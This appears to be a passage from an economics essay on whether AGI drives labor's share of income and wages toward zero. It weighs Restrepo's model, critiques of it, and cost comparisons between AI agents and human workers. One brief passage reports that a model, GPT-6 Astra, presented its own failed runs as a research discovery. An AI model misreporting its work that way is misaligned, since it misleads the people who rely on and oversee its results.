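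The stock of compute has grown a great deal since 2023, the date of the estimate Restrepo uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts it at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 simple (8-bit) operations a second, so the total is at least 3 × 10^22 a second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so 10^23 is a reasonable round figure for the end of 2026. Part of the increase over Restrepo's number may come from counting simpler operations.

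| Operations a second per worker | Compute to replace 4 billion workers | Multiple of the 2026 stock | Years to reach it at 2.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 4 × 10^24 | 40 | 4 |
| 10^16 | 4 × 10^25 | 400 | 6 |
| 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 4,000 | 9 |
| 10^18 | 4 × 10^27 | 40,000 | 11 |

A thousandfold difference in estimates of the brain's computing power shifts the date by only seven years, because compute is growing so quickly. If that growth continued, the bound would fall from one half to 10 percent in a little over two years, and to 1 percent in about five.

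Benzell expects a very large fall in the labor share but gives less than a 10 percent chance that it drops below 1 percent within a century of AGI. A century is more than enough time on these numbers, so he must doubt the premises. His example is a Jewish ceremony in which parents pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family, a service he thinks no AI could provide.

The brain is a poor guide to α, however, because α depends on how much compute AI needs to do the work, not how much it would need to imitate the person doing it. A person takes a few minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers by hand, while a computer needs at most a few hundred operations. For arithmetic, α is therefore a few operations per second of human work, not 10^16. For work where compute has to make up for a missing human touch, α could be higher than any estimate of the brain's compute.

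Better algorithms also reduce α. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian 2025), a response to Restrepo, cites an estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Suppose α were 10^13 for the hardest work each person can do. Replacing everyone would then take 4 × 10^22 operations a second, less than the existing stock of compute, and the bound on the labor share would already be 29 percent. The actual labor share is far higher, so α must still be much larger than 10^13, or infinite, for much of the work people do.

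Counting operations is also a crude measure of the supply of compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls its chip totals an imperfect proxy because they rely on specifications on paper. Memory and the connections between chips matter too. In the year when raw operations grew 2.6-fold, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The table is therefore best read as showing how fast the bound would fall once it started to matter, not when it would start to matter.

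### A gradual or a sudden change

Restrepo finds that the route to this outcome depends on whether the algorithms or the compute to run them arrive first.

If compute is the limit, AI could already do the work, but compute has more valuable uses. Firms automate a task only when the wage reaches the cost of the compute that would replace the worker, so they start with the tasks that need the least compute. Workers leave such a task gradually, and their wage slips as compute becomes cheaper, until nobody does the task. Their wage then rises again, because more compute makes their remaining tasks more valuable. Total wages rise throughout, and the wage doesn't drop when firms automate the hardest task, because by then it already equals the cost of the compute.

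If algorithms limit automation, compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Suppose the report-writing economy has 10,000 units of compute, but AI can't yet interview. The 100 interviewers limit output to 100 reports an hour. Extra compute is worthless, so the interviewers receive all the income, one report an hour each. Once AI can interview, output rises to 1,080 reports an hour, the wage falls to 0.8, and the labor share immediately drops from 100 percent to 7 percent.

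In this second case, every group of workers eventually takes such a cut when AI can do the last of their tasks, because their extra pay depended on nobody else being able to do that task. Until then, they may earn far more than workers whose pay was cut earlier, as the "superstar" workers do in Korinek and Suh's model.

Thompson and colleagues expect compute to hold back the automation of some tasks and algorithms to hold back others. Restrepo's slides on the model, *We Wont Be Missed*, suggest that very valuable uses such as scientific research could absorb so much compute that little is left to automate the rest of the economy. That would make the change more gradual, but it would not help workers whose tasks need little compute, since firms could automate those tasks even if compute were expensive.

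### Do the objections change the wage or the labor share?

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can replace every kind of work, since people watch athletes, for example, partly because the athletes are human. They concede that this limit matters little for growth, because AI only has to do enough of the work for output to keep rising. The limit matters for the labor share only if work that depends on being human is a bottleneck. Restrepo doubts that sports or the arts could be bottlenecks, since they compete with entertainment that AI can make.

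People may want to work for the sake of working once they have met their basic needs. That could keep many people in jobs, but people accept less pay for work they enjoy, so their work wouldn't do much to raise labor's share.

A better objection is to the baseline in Restrepo's claim that workers as a group gain from AGI. Like the wage floor in Korinek and Suh's model, the claim rests on a comparison with an economy without machines, not with today's economy. In the example, the wage is 0.5 reports with no compute, 1 when AI can only write, and 0.8 when it can also interview. Restrepo's claim holds in that economy because 0.8 is more than 0.5, but workers would still be right to fear the last step, which lowers their wage from 1 to 0.8.

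Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption of constant returns to scale. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on services such as health care and education, so doubling output doesn't double demand for everything. Production may also need scarce inputs, such as rare earth minerals, that neither people nor AI can make.

Neither point changes the upper bound on the labor share. The bound requires only that firms never pay more for a worker than for the equivalent compute, regardless of what consumers want or what else production needs. Income that goes to mineral owners reduces labor's share further.

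However, scarce inputs could make wages fall. In Restrepo's model, A is eventually constant, so each unit of compute stays as valuable as the last. If production also needs minerals or land, more compute has to share the same supply of them, and A declines. If these inputs receive a constant 5 percent of income, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the wage by about 11 percent. The wage falls faster if the inputs are harder to replace than a constant share implies. Restrepo answers that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, which would slow the decline but might not stop it. Benzell is less optimistic, since an AI economy could use up the resources that people need to produce anything at all.

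### Hanson's falling wage

The economist Robin Hanson reached a gloomier conclusion in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), which reported that wages could fall as fast as computer prices. A fuller version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, explains why. At first, computers are expensive and do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. They make people in all other jobs more productive, and wages rise. Once machines can do nearly everything, investors keep adding them until each one earns only enough to cover its cost. People who do the same work earn the same amount, so their wages fall as machines get cheaper.

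In Hanson's main example, computer prices halve every two years. World output grows 45 percent a year instead of 4.3 percent, while wages halve every two years and could drop below what a person needs to live on. People could still become richer on average if they owned enough of the machines. Machines could go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three quarters in four years if people's advantage over computers is three times as large in some jobs as in others and output per person grows 22 percent a year.

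The wage settles at a positive level in Restrepo's model and collapses in Hanson's because Hanson includes factories, roads and other capital that doesn't become cheaper the way computers do. When machine workers multiply faster than everything they work with, each one adds less and less output. Including other capital seems more realistic than modeling an economy with no inputs except people and compute, but Hanson also assumes that computer prices fall forever, and the wage would stop falling if they stopped.

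Hanson allows for one exception, in which people spend a constant 5 percent of income on services that only a human can provide. Wages would then rise along with output and depend on demand for those services instead of the price of a computer.

### Can machines make more machines without people?

Thompson and colleagues' main objection is that Restrepo simply assumes compute will keep growing. If it stopped growing, the labor share would stop falling, and if it stopped early enough, labor could keep most of its income. They note that yearly gains in the performance of ordinary computer processors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. They also cite a study of computer vision which found that, for many tasks AI can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They mention that the best AI scored 16 percent on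 a test of unfamiliar puzzles in August 2025, but models have improved too fast since then for that score to be a guide to what AI can't do.

Compute has continued to grow since they wrote. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. This only partly answers the objection, because much of the growth came from higher spending, and spending on chips can't grow faster than the economy forever. But if AI produced most of the economy's output, more compute would generate more income to spend on compute. That income could fund further growth even if chips didn't get cheaper, provided that AI could also do the work of making them.

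Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, show that the labor share can depend on whether robots can replicate themselves. In their model, people save and machinery accumulates, but technology does not improve. Making robots takes machinery and labor, and the labor can come from people or from other robots. Robots can replicate themselves if, when machinery is nearly free, the work of one robot is enough to make more than one robot. In that case, the labor share goes to zero.

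In the paper's simplest example, a robot does the work of ν people, and one person with unlimited machinery can make two robots, so a robot can make 2ν robots. If ν is more than one half, robots multiply without human help, and the price of robots and the wage both stay bounded. If people also save enough, capital continues to accumulate and the labor share tends to zero. If ν is one half or less, robots are never worth making, and labor receives half of all income forever.

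When self-replication fails, making robots takes human labor, so robots become more expensive as wages rise. Ray and Mookherjee prove that labor then keeps a positive share of income, as long as capital and labor are complements. When self-replication succeeds, wages can still grow without limit if there are always occupations where robots are far worse than people and retraining for them never becomes too expensive. Wages in Restrepo's model cannot grow without limit because it has a finite number of kinds of work, so α has a maximum. But even if wages rise, Ray and Mookherjee find that the labor share approaches zero unless consumers spend an increasing part of their income on what people are still best at making.

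AI would be self-replicating if AI systems and the robots they control could mine the materials, build the chip plants, wire the data centers and supply the power, and end up with more compute than they used. Restrepo assumes that AGI exists, so AI could do all of this work, but not necessarily with a surplus of compute. If AI used more compute to build a data center than it provided over its lifetime, compute could grow only as fast as people could build more of it.

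## What does it cost to have compute do a worker's task today?

In Restrepo's model, no firm pays a worker more than it would pay for compute that does the same work. Whether that cap affects anyone's wage yet depends on the current price of AI work, including the cost of any part people still have to do.

### The cost of a finished task

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. They charge one price for tokens the model reads and a higher price for tokens it writes. Some attempts fail, and people have to find out which ones, so

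cost of a finished task = (tokens × price) / success rate + wage × hours of checking and repair

Dividing by the success rate assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the model can't do the task, repeated attempts only add cost.

Suppose a task takes a software engineer four hours and she costs $120 an hour, the rate given by Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* Her work costs $480. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable general model, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. An attempt that reads 240,000 tokens and writes 120,000 therefore costs $6.72. That is also the model's average cost per task, at its "High" effort setting, on a test of whether its code is good enough to merge into real software projects. At the next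 setting up, it passes 49 percent of the time. If half of all attempts succeed, a finished task takes two attempts and $13.44 of tokens. The rest of the cost depends on how long the engineer spends on each attempt:

| Checking and repair per attempt | Human hours per finished task | Total cost | Hourly pay above which AI is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $13 | $3.36 |
| 30 minutes | 1 | $133 | $4.48 |
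| 90 minutes | 3 | $373 | $13.44 |
| 2 hours | 4 | $493 | AI is never cheaper |

The last column is the token cost divided by the hours saved. With half an hour of checking per attempt, tokens make up a tenth of the total cost, and halving their price lowers the total only from $133 to $127. With two hours of checking, the engineer may as well do the task herself, even if the tokens are free.

Restrepo's cap describes the case where nobody checks the AI's work. In the other cases, the firm buys fewer hours of engineering per task but still pays the full wage for each hour. AI then affects the engineer's pay by changing how much engineering firms want in total. That amount could rise if software becomes cheap enough.

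### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen quickly. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, find that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats one of their examples. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could get 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the price of AI performance is falling six times as fast as the price of computing power, so most of the decline must come from sources other than cheaper chips, chiefly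 models that need less computing.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the quality-adjusted posted prices of 3,208 models fall by about half in a year, which is roughly the decline Emberson and Roodman find in three months. Part of the difference is that Emberson and Roodman follow whichever model is cheapest at the time, and customers get that saving only if they keep switching models. In Zhu's data, the price of any one model falls by only about 10 percent a year. Zhu's estimate is also fragile, because leaving out tests whose answers may have leaked into the models' training data changes the rate of decline by two thirds.

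Zhu finds that the price of a completed task has stopped falling, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning and their token use has grown faster than token prices have dropped. Fable 5.2, an extreme case, took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on a set of general tests, and wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median competitor (O'Shei 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). Spending more doesn't always produce better work. On the coding test, raising the model's effort to the maximum increased the cost per task from $6.72 to $44.70, but the model scored lower than at the setting just below.

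A firm may still save money by paying more for tokens. In a pilot experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as users of the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. At $150 an hour, the rate METR uses for a junior AI researcher, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, so a firm should be willing to pay up to that much extra for the stronger model.

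### Agents and people on the same work

GDPval, OpenAI's test based on real professional work, provides the most favorable comparison for AI. Models completed its tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than experts did, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). The best model's work was at least as good as the expert's on 47.6 percent of tasks. But the cost figure covers only the tokens. If an expert has to spend a tenth of the original time reviewing the result, the task can't become more than ten times cheaper, whatever the model costs.

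Ord uses METR's data on programming to compare costs at different task lengths, dividing the cost of running an agent on a task by the hours a person would need for it. At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per human hour of work, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Longer tasks cost more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks at the limit of its ability, which it failed half the time. Ord warns that the figures for OpenAI's models relied on the prices of an older model and may be several times too high.

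Ord infers that the best agents may become uneconomical just as they become capable. The research group Epoch AI replies that high costs per use don't last, because the price of a given capability falls so fast. The reply seems right about any one task. If o3's $350 cost fell 13-fold a year, it would reach the engineer's $120 in five months. Even if it only halved each year, that would take about 18 months. Ord's argument implies a delay between when AI can first do a task and when its doing so lowers anyone's wage.

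METR's comparison from July 2026 is less favorable to AI because it uses a problem that skilled people have already worked on for two years. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimates that a further 1 percent gain in speed takes people about 16 hours, or $2,500. It then gave agents up to $10,000 each and compared their results with what people would have achieved for the same money. GPT-5 was not the better value at any budget. GPT-5.5 was the better value only on budgets below $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 only on budgets below $3,300.

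These figures depend heavily on the human estimate. If people could gain 1 percent for $1,000, the budget for Opus 4.8 would drop from $3,300 to $120. Stronger models have also come out since. How the agents spent the money may matter more than the totals. In most runs, 70 to 90 percent went on chips for experiments, which the formula above leaves out. Two of the most prolific human contributors told METR they had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records combined. They chose their experiments more carefully, while the agents tried hundreds of small variations. METR thinks a better setup would cut the agents' costs but wouldn't greatly change the comparison.

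Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models met 65 percent of the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Catching that mistake takes nearly as much expertise as running the experiment. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these newer models also fell short of the employee standard.

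Standard tests also tend to overstate the cost of the human alternative. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, so the human completion times it reports resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the project would often be faster.

### An expensive case

In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for an American standard. The attack effectively halved the scheme's key strength. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the prices customers pay. One researcher, who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, gave occasional guidance.

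The $100,000 comes to almost $1,700 for each hour the system ran, far more than a cryptographer's wage. But it would pay a researcher at $150 an hour for only about four months, and HAWK had survived two years of expert review, so AI was probably much cheaper than people for this result. However, $100,000 is the cost of a project that succeeded. If only one in five such projects succeeded, each success would cost $500,000.

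The HAWK result was easy to check by running the attack on a computer and seeing whether it recovered the key. For about the same price, the model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Nobody can run that attack in practice, so Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to confirm it and write it up. At $150 an hour, 300 hours of their time would add $45,000 to the cost.

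### Does AI work sell at marginal cost?

All of these are prices to customers, which may be well above the cost of running the models. Firms compare these prices, not the running cost, with a worker's pay, so a markup on AI raises the cap on wages.

Markups are hard to infer from published prices. Anthropic cut its token prices by 20 percent when Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1, but lower costs or stronger competition could equally explain the cut. A model with a higher price per token can also cost less per task. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, yet it cost $12.82 per task to match the score that Fable 5.2 reached for $6.72.

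Scarcity can keep prices up even without markups, because customers bid against one another for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that American investment in computing infrastructure has doubled to 1.4 percent of GDP. It also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million of the most advanced agents at once. Because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, these agents could work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time workers, or 3 to 18 percent of a world workforce of 4 billion.

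If an hour of an agent's work replaced an hour of a person's, firms could not replace everyone at today's prices, because they would bid up the price of compute long before they finished. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it recently has, the compute shortage would last two to four years after 2027. The shortage would protect only workers whose tasks need the best models, because the same memory could run billions of agents based on efficient open models.

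Electricity is a small part of the price of compute. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts. If cooling and other equipment double that, an hour of use costs 14 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, far less than it costs to rent the chip. Limited power supply matters mainly because it restricts how many chips a company can run.

### Physical work

A robot adds a hardware cost that cheaper tokens don't reduce. Suppose a cleaning robot costs $60,000 and lasts 12,000 working hours. That is $5 an hour before repairs, energy and supervision. If it cleans half as fast as a person, it costs $10 for each hour of human work it replaces. If the building also needs it for only half of those 12,000 hours before it becomes obsolete, the cost rises to $20. The price of its AI could fall 13-fold without changing any of these figures. Robots get cheaper as factories make more of them, but there is no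 reason to expect their prices to fall as fast as those of AI models. The cap on pay for physical work should therefore fall more slowly than the cap on pay for office work.

### Where the cap already binds

The cap binds where AI usually succeeds on the first attempt and a computer, or a person at a glance, can check the result. Basic charts are one example. Epoch AI dropped them from its test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one in a single try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate making them. In an Epoch AI and Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed Americans, one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor.

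Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think the best model, Fable 5.2, is already too expensive for many tasks. Those tasks go to a cheaper model if one is good enough, and otherwise stay with people.

So far the cap applies to the prices of particular tasks more than to the wages of whole occupations. A freelancer who sells only basic charts can't charge much more than the tokens and a quick check of the output would cost. An employee who used to make the same charts can spend that time on work that AI still gets wrong, and her pay depends on what that work is worth.

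## Can wages rise while the labor share falls?

Wages can rise while the labor share falls, and recently they have. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay in American nonfarm business rose 0.7 percent after inflation while labor's share of output fell. The average wage equals the labor share times output per worker, so with the share down from 63.9 to 52.7 percent since 2000, output per hour had to grow 21 percent just to keep pay from falling. Economists disagree about whether output would necessarily grow enough to offset the decline if AI pushed the labor share toward zero.

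### A zone without AGI

Restrepo argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. Suppose that, some years after AGI arrives, a representative 1 percent of workers move to a zone where nobody uses it and organize their work as people did before. With constant returns to scale, they produce 1 percent of the old output. In Restrepo's starting economy, which has no compute, all output went to wages. The rest of the economy loses what these workers added, which under competition equals their current pay. A competitive economy already employs people where they add most, so the move cannot raise total output. The workers' current pay must therefore be at least as high as the old wage.

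The argument is valid, but it assumes that the people in the zone need only one another, while real workers also need machines and land. The need for machines alone does not necessarily overturn the result. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, prove that better technology raises the average wage if returns to scale are constant, markets stay competitive, the interest rate does not change, and investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods.

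Factories that don't use the new technology can keep wages from falling. A factory with 100 workers and $20 million of machines might produce $10 million a year after paying for materials. If the machines lose 10 percent of their value each year and the interest rate is 5 percent, they cost $3 million a year, which leaves $70,000 per worker. As long as machines cost no more than before, workers can earn $70,000 this way, so no employer can pay them less. But if the interest rate rises to 15 percent, the machines cost $5 million a year, which leaves only $50,000 per worker unless the factory can manage with fewer machines.

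Caselli and Manning cite data showing that investment goods have been getting cheaper relative to consumer goods. Their assumption about the interest rate is weaker, because AI could make capital much more profitable.

### Is the labor share too high?

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further and argue that a lower labor share would raise wages in every country they study. Write the wage as w = λy, where λ is the labor share and y is output per hour. Automation lowers λ but may raise y. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to λ gives

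∂ln w/∂λ = 1/λ + ∂ln y/∂λ

The wage is highest where this equals zero, at

λ* = −1 / (∂ln y/∂λ)

When the actual labor share is above the threshold λ*, automation that lowers the share raises the wage. Autor and Kausik prove that, for a given family of technologies, λ* depends only on capital per hour of work.

Autor and Kausik then estimate the effect for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for eleven other rich countries since 1995. By their estimates, the labor share is above λ* in all twelve, so a fall in the share raises the wage. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the share (from 60 to 59.4 percent of output, say) raises the wage by 2.4 percent. The American share fell by about 0.1 percent a year, which implies that the decline added roughly 0.24 percent a year to wage growth, or 16 percent of the growth that occurred. In the other countries the share rose slightly, and the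 two estimate that this held wage growth back by about 6 percent.

For the American figure to be right, output per hour must rise 3.4 percent for each 1 percent fall in the labor share. Autor and Kausik do not get this number by observing what happened to output after firms automated. It comes mostly from the form of their production function. They estimate an American capital-labor elasticity of 0.92, so the function is close to Cobb-Douglas:

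y = A × k^(1 − λ)

Here k is capital per hour of work and A is overall productivity, which they hold fixed while λ changes. If k is $200, about what their American estimate implies, and the labor share falls from 60 to 57 percent, output is multiplied by 200^0.03, a gain of 17 percent, and the wage rises 11 percent. If we measure the same capital in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2, output is multiplied by 0.2^0.03, a loss of 5 percent, and the wage falls 9 percent.

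The effect of automation on wages can't depend on whether an economist measures capital in dollars or thousands of dollars, but it appears to when the exponent changes and A is held fixed. In dollars, holding A fixed assumes that more and less automated methods are equally productive when a worker has $1 of capital per hour, so the more automated method is much more productive at $200. In thousands of dollars, it assumes that the two methods are equally productive at $1,000, so the more automated one is less productive at $200. Nothing in the data favors either assumption. How much output rises when a firm automates depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker, which the formula doesn't include.

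The theorem is correct, but the estimates for the twelve countries and the 16 percent figure are not good evidence that further automation would raise wages. Autor and Kausik also limit their claim to competitive economies. They expect wages to fall too if the labor share falls because firms gain market power.

### When automation outruns investment

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths to see whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep wages up. All four start from the version of their model that represents a modern economy. Capital loses 10 percent of its value a year, and households save the amount that maximizes their lifetime welfare. Automation is the only source of technical progress.

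| Scenario | Pace of automation | Path of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Grow at about 2 percent a year, slightly slower than output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, then a slow, endless remainder | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

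Wages collapse when people are no longer scarce relative to the tasks that need them, and a worker then earns only what a unit of capital earns. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage falls 64 percent, from 1.40 at the start to 0.50 after the collapse, while output growth rises to 18 percent a year. In the two AGI scenarios, no amount of saving prevents the collapse, because once machines can do every task, adding another machine no longer makes a worker more productive.

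Caselli and Manning's theorem does not apply here because the interest rate rises. The yearly return on a unit of capital, before depreciation, rises from 0.16 to 0.50. Further investment does not bring it back down, because machines that can do all the work do not need workers to operate them.

If some tasks always remain, the outcome depends on a race between automation and investment. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, capital can grow at 18 percent a year in the long run. Let a be the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Their formulas then give

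- wage growth of 2a percent a year if a is 9 or less
- wage growth of 2 × (18 − a) percent a year if a is between 9 and 18
- a fall to 0.50, with no further growth, if a is above 18

Faster automation therefore helps workers up to a point and then hurts them. At 12 percent, output grows 18 percent a year and wages grow 12 percent, so wages double about every six years while the labor share shrinks toward zero. (Korinek and Suh's proposition puts the long-run share in this range at one, but the formula in their appendix gives zero, as it must when wages grow more slowly than output.)

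A government could try to keep automation at the pace that is best for wages. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would have to start slowing automation after 14 years. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it otherwise could.

The 0.50 floor also depends on constant overall productivity. When Korinek and Suh let machines automate research too, productivity rises and raises the floor, so wages start growing again even though people are no longer scarce.

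### Competition for land, energy and minerals

Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if the economy needs other scarce inputs, because the zone would have to compete with AI for them. Suppose 100 people farm 100 acres, and output is the square root of the product of workers and acres. They produce 100 units of food, of which 50 go to wages and 50 to rent. AI then adds the equivalent of 300 workers. Output doubles to 200, but each worker, human or artificial, has a quarter as much land. Total human wages fall to 25, 75 goes to AI, and rent rises to 100.

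Restrepo's weaker claim is that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs must still rise. In the example, it rises from 100 to 125, but this doesn't guarantee a gain for a worker who owns no land.

This example exaggerates the fall in wages because landowners receive half of all income in it, far more than they do now. Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will strictly limit growth soon. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, and the rare-earth metals in electronics are widespread at low concentrations, so people could extract them with enough energy.

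Even a modest dependence on scarce inputs can eventually lower wages. Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor that receives 10 percent of income to their business-as-usual scenario, in which wages otherwise grow forever. With this factor, wages peak after about 10 years. After about 25 years, labor is no longer scarce, and the wage falls toward 0.14, well below the floor in the AGI scenarios.

This is because each additional machine has fewer minerals to work with, so investment stops once a machine earns only enough to cover its depreciation and a 4 percent return. Automation continues and, however slow it is, eventually overtakes investment. But the model allows no progress in using or finding minerals, and its 10 percent share for minerals is more than twice what all natural resources receive today. The model is therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its timing.

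### Why theory alone does not settle the wage

Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) that economic theory predicts much higher output and a much lower labor share, but not whether their product rises or falls. When capital is all of one kind, the result depends on returns to scale and on whether people and machines are perfect substitutes:

| Returns to scale | Imperfect substitutes (elasticity above one) | Perfect substitutes |
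|---|---|---|
| Decreasing, as when land is scarce | Wages may rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Theory does not determine the wage |
| Increasing, as when a larger economy can specialize more | Wages rise | Wages rise |

With constant returns and imperfect substitutes, the slight difference between people and machines becomes worth a lot as machines become plentiful. In one of Trammell's examples, output is (√K + √L)², so the elasticity of substitution is 2. If capital per worker grows from 1 unit to 100, the labor share falls from 50 to 9 percent, but the wage rises from 2 to 11. In Yango's model, the wage also rises while the labor share falls whenever the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI is above one but below the wage threshold of about 3.

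If people and machines are perfect substitutes, output is a multiple of capital plus a multiple of labor, and the multiple on labor is the wage. Trammell objects that Korinek and Suh had no good reason to conclude that this wage would be low. By his account, they fit a production function to today's economy, then made capital and labor perfect substitutes while holding one parameter fixed. They could just as well have held a different combination of parameters fixed, which would have given a different wage.

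Korinek and Suh's own numbers support his point. They assume that one unit of capital can do one person's work in any automated task. At their starting wage, that unit costs about eight and a half months' pay. Suppose instead that it takes 5.4 units, or almost four years' pay, and that machines currently do 40 percent of tasks rather than 61 percent. With overall productivity adjusted to match, the model still has the same output, capital and labor share today. But the wage after full automation is only about a sixth lower than today's, instead of almost two thirds lower. Whether wages collapse in the AGI scenarios therefore depends on how much capital it takes to match a person, which cannot be inferred from today's labor share.

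Trammell warns that economists can also be too optimistic if they treat all capital as interchangeable. Suppose one sector uses only robots. In another, people work with ordinary equipment, and capital receives a third of income. If robots become twice as productive, investors move capital into the robot sector until equipment earns the same higher return. People are left with about a third of the equipment they had, and their wage falls 29 percent, even though returns to scale are constant and people and machines are not perfect substitutes. In this model, wages rise only if technology that makes people more productive improves at least half as fast as the robots do.

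*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) suggests why people's advantages over AI might not last. In its model, work produces data, and the data improve AI at that kind of work. If tasks are complements, the economy needs more of what AI does badly, so people do more of it and generate the data that AI lacked, and wages stagnate. Wages can grow without limit if tasks are easy enough to substitute for one another.

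In most of these models of falling wages, automation makes something workers need more expensive. This is capital in general in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, land in the farming example, and ordinary equipment in Trammell's two-sector economy. The return on capital and the rent on land and energy are therefore worth watching alongside the labor share. If both stay low while AI spreads, workers can keep producing at least what they produce now, and competition should keep average pay from falling. If either rises sharply, average pay can fall even as output booms.

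### Average and individual wages

The average wage can rise even if most workers lose pay. Suppose 100 people each earn $50,000. Automation cuts the pay of 90 of them to $30,000 and raises the pay of the other ten to $300,000. The average rises 14 percent, even though 90 of the workers earn 40 percent less than before.

Caselli and Manning prove that, under their assumptions, better technology must raise the real wage of at least one type of worker, even if investment goods become relatively more expensive. If people can move freely between occupations, differences in pay reflect only training and working conditions, so all wages rise together. They consider this a reasonable description of the long run, when people choose their occupations at the start of their careers. But a 50-year-old translator cannot easily change occupations, and AI may change an occupation several times within one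 career.

In each of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, employment shifts away from cognitive occupations, where wages grow more slowly than they would without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster. Even in the most extreme scenario, where GDP is 32 percent higher, AI would slow a programmer's wage growth and speed up an electrician's.

The average wage can also rise because people lose their jobs. If the lowest-paid tenth of workers stop working, the average goes up although nobody has had a raise. Most of the models avoid this problem by assuming that everyone keeps working at whatever wage the market offers. If many people would rather stop working, total pay divided by the adult population would be a better measure of AI's effect on workers than the average wage of those who still have jobs.

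## What happens if some tasks are never automated?

If machines never become able to do some essential tasks, labor's share of income can rise as AI improves. Restrepo's prediction that this share falls to zero requires α, the compute needed to replace a unit of labor, to be finite for every task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks to his model. In this extended model, people keep working however much compute there is, as long as α is infinite for at least one essential physical task. Their earnings depend on how scarce their work is compared with everything machines do.

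### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described the mechanism in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker produces many times more than one did then. Concert halls still have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so tickets become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people don't cut back much on concerts, they spend a growing part of their income on them. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It also drives up the cost of schools and hospitals and raises the pay of the people who work there.

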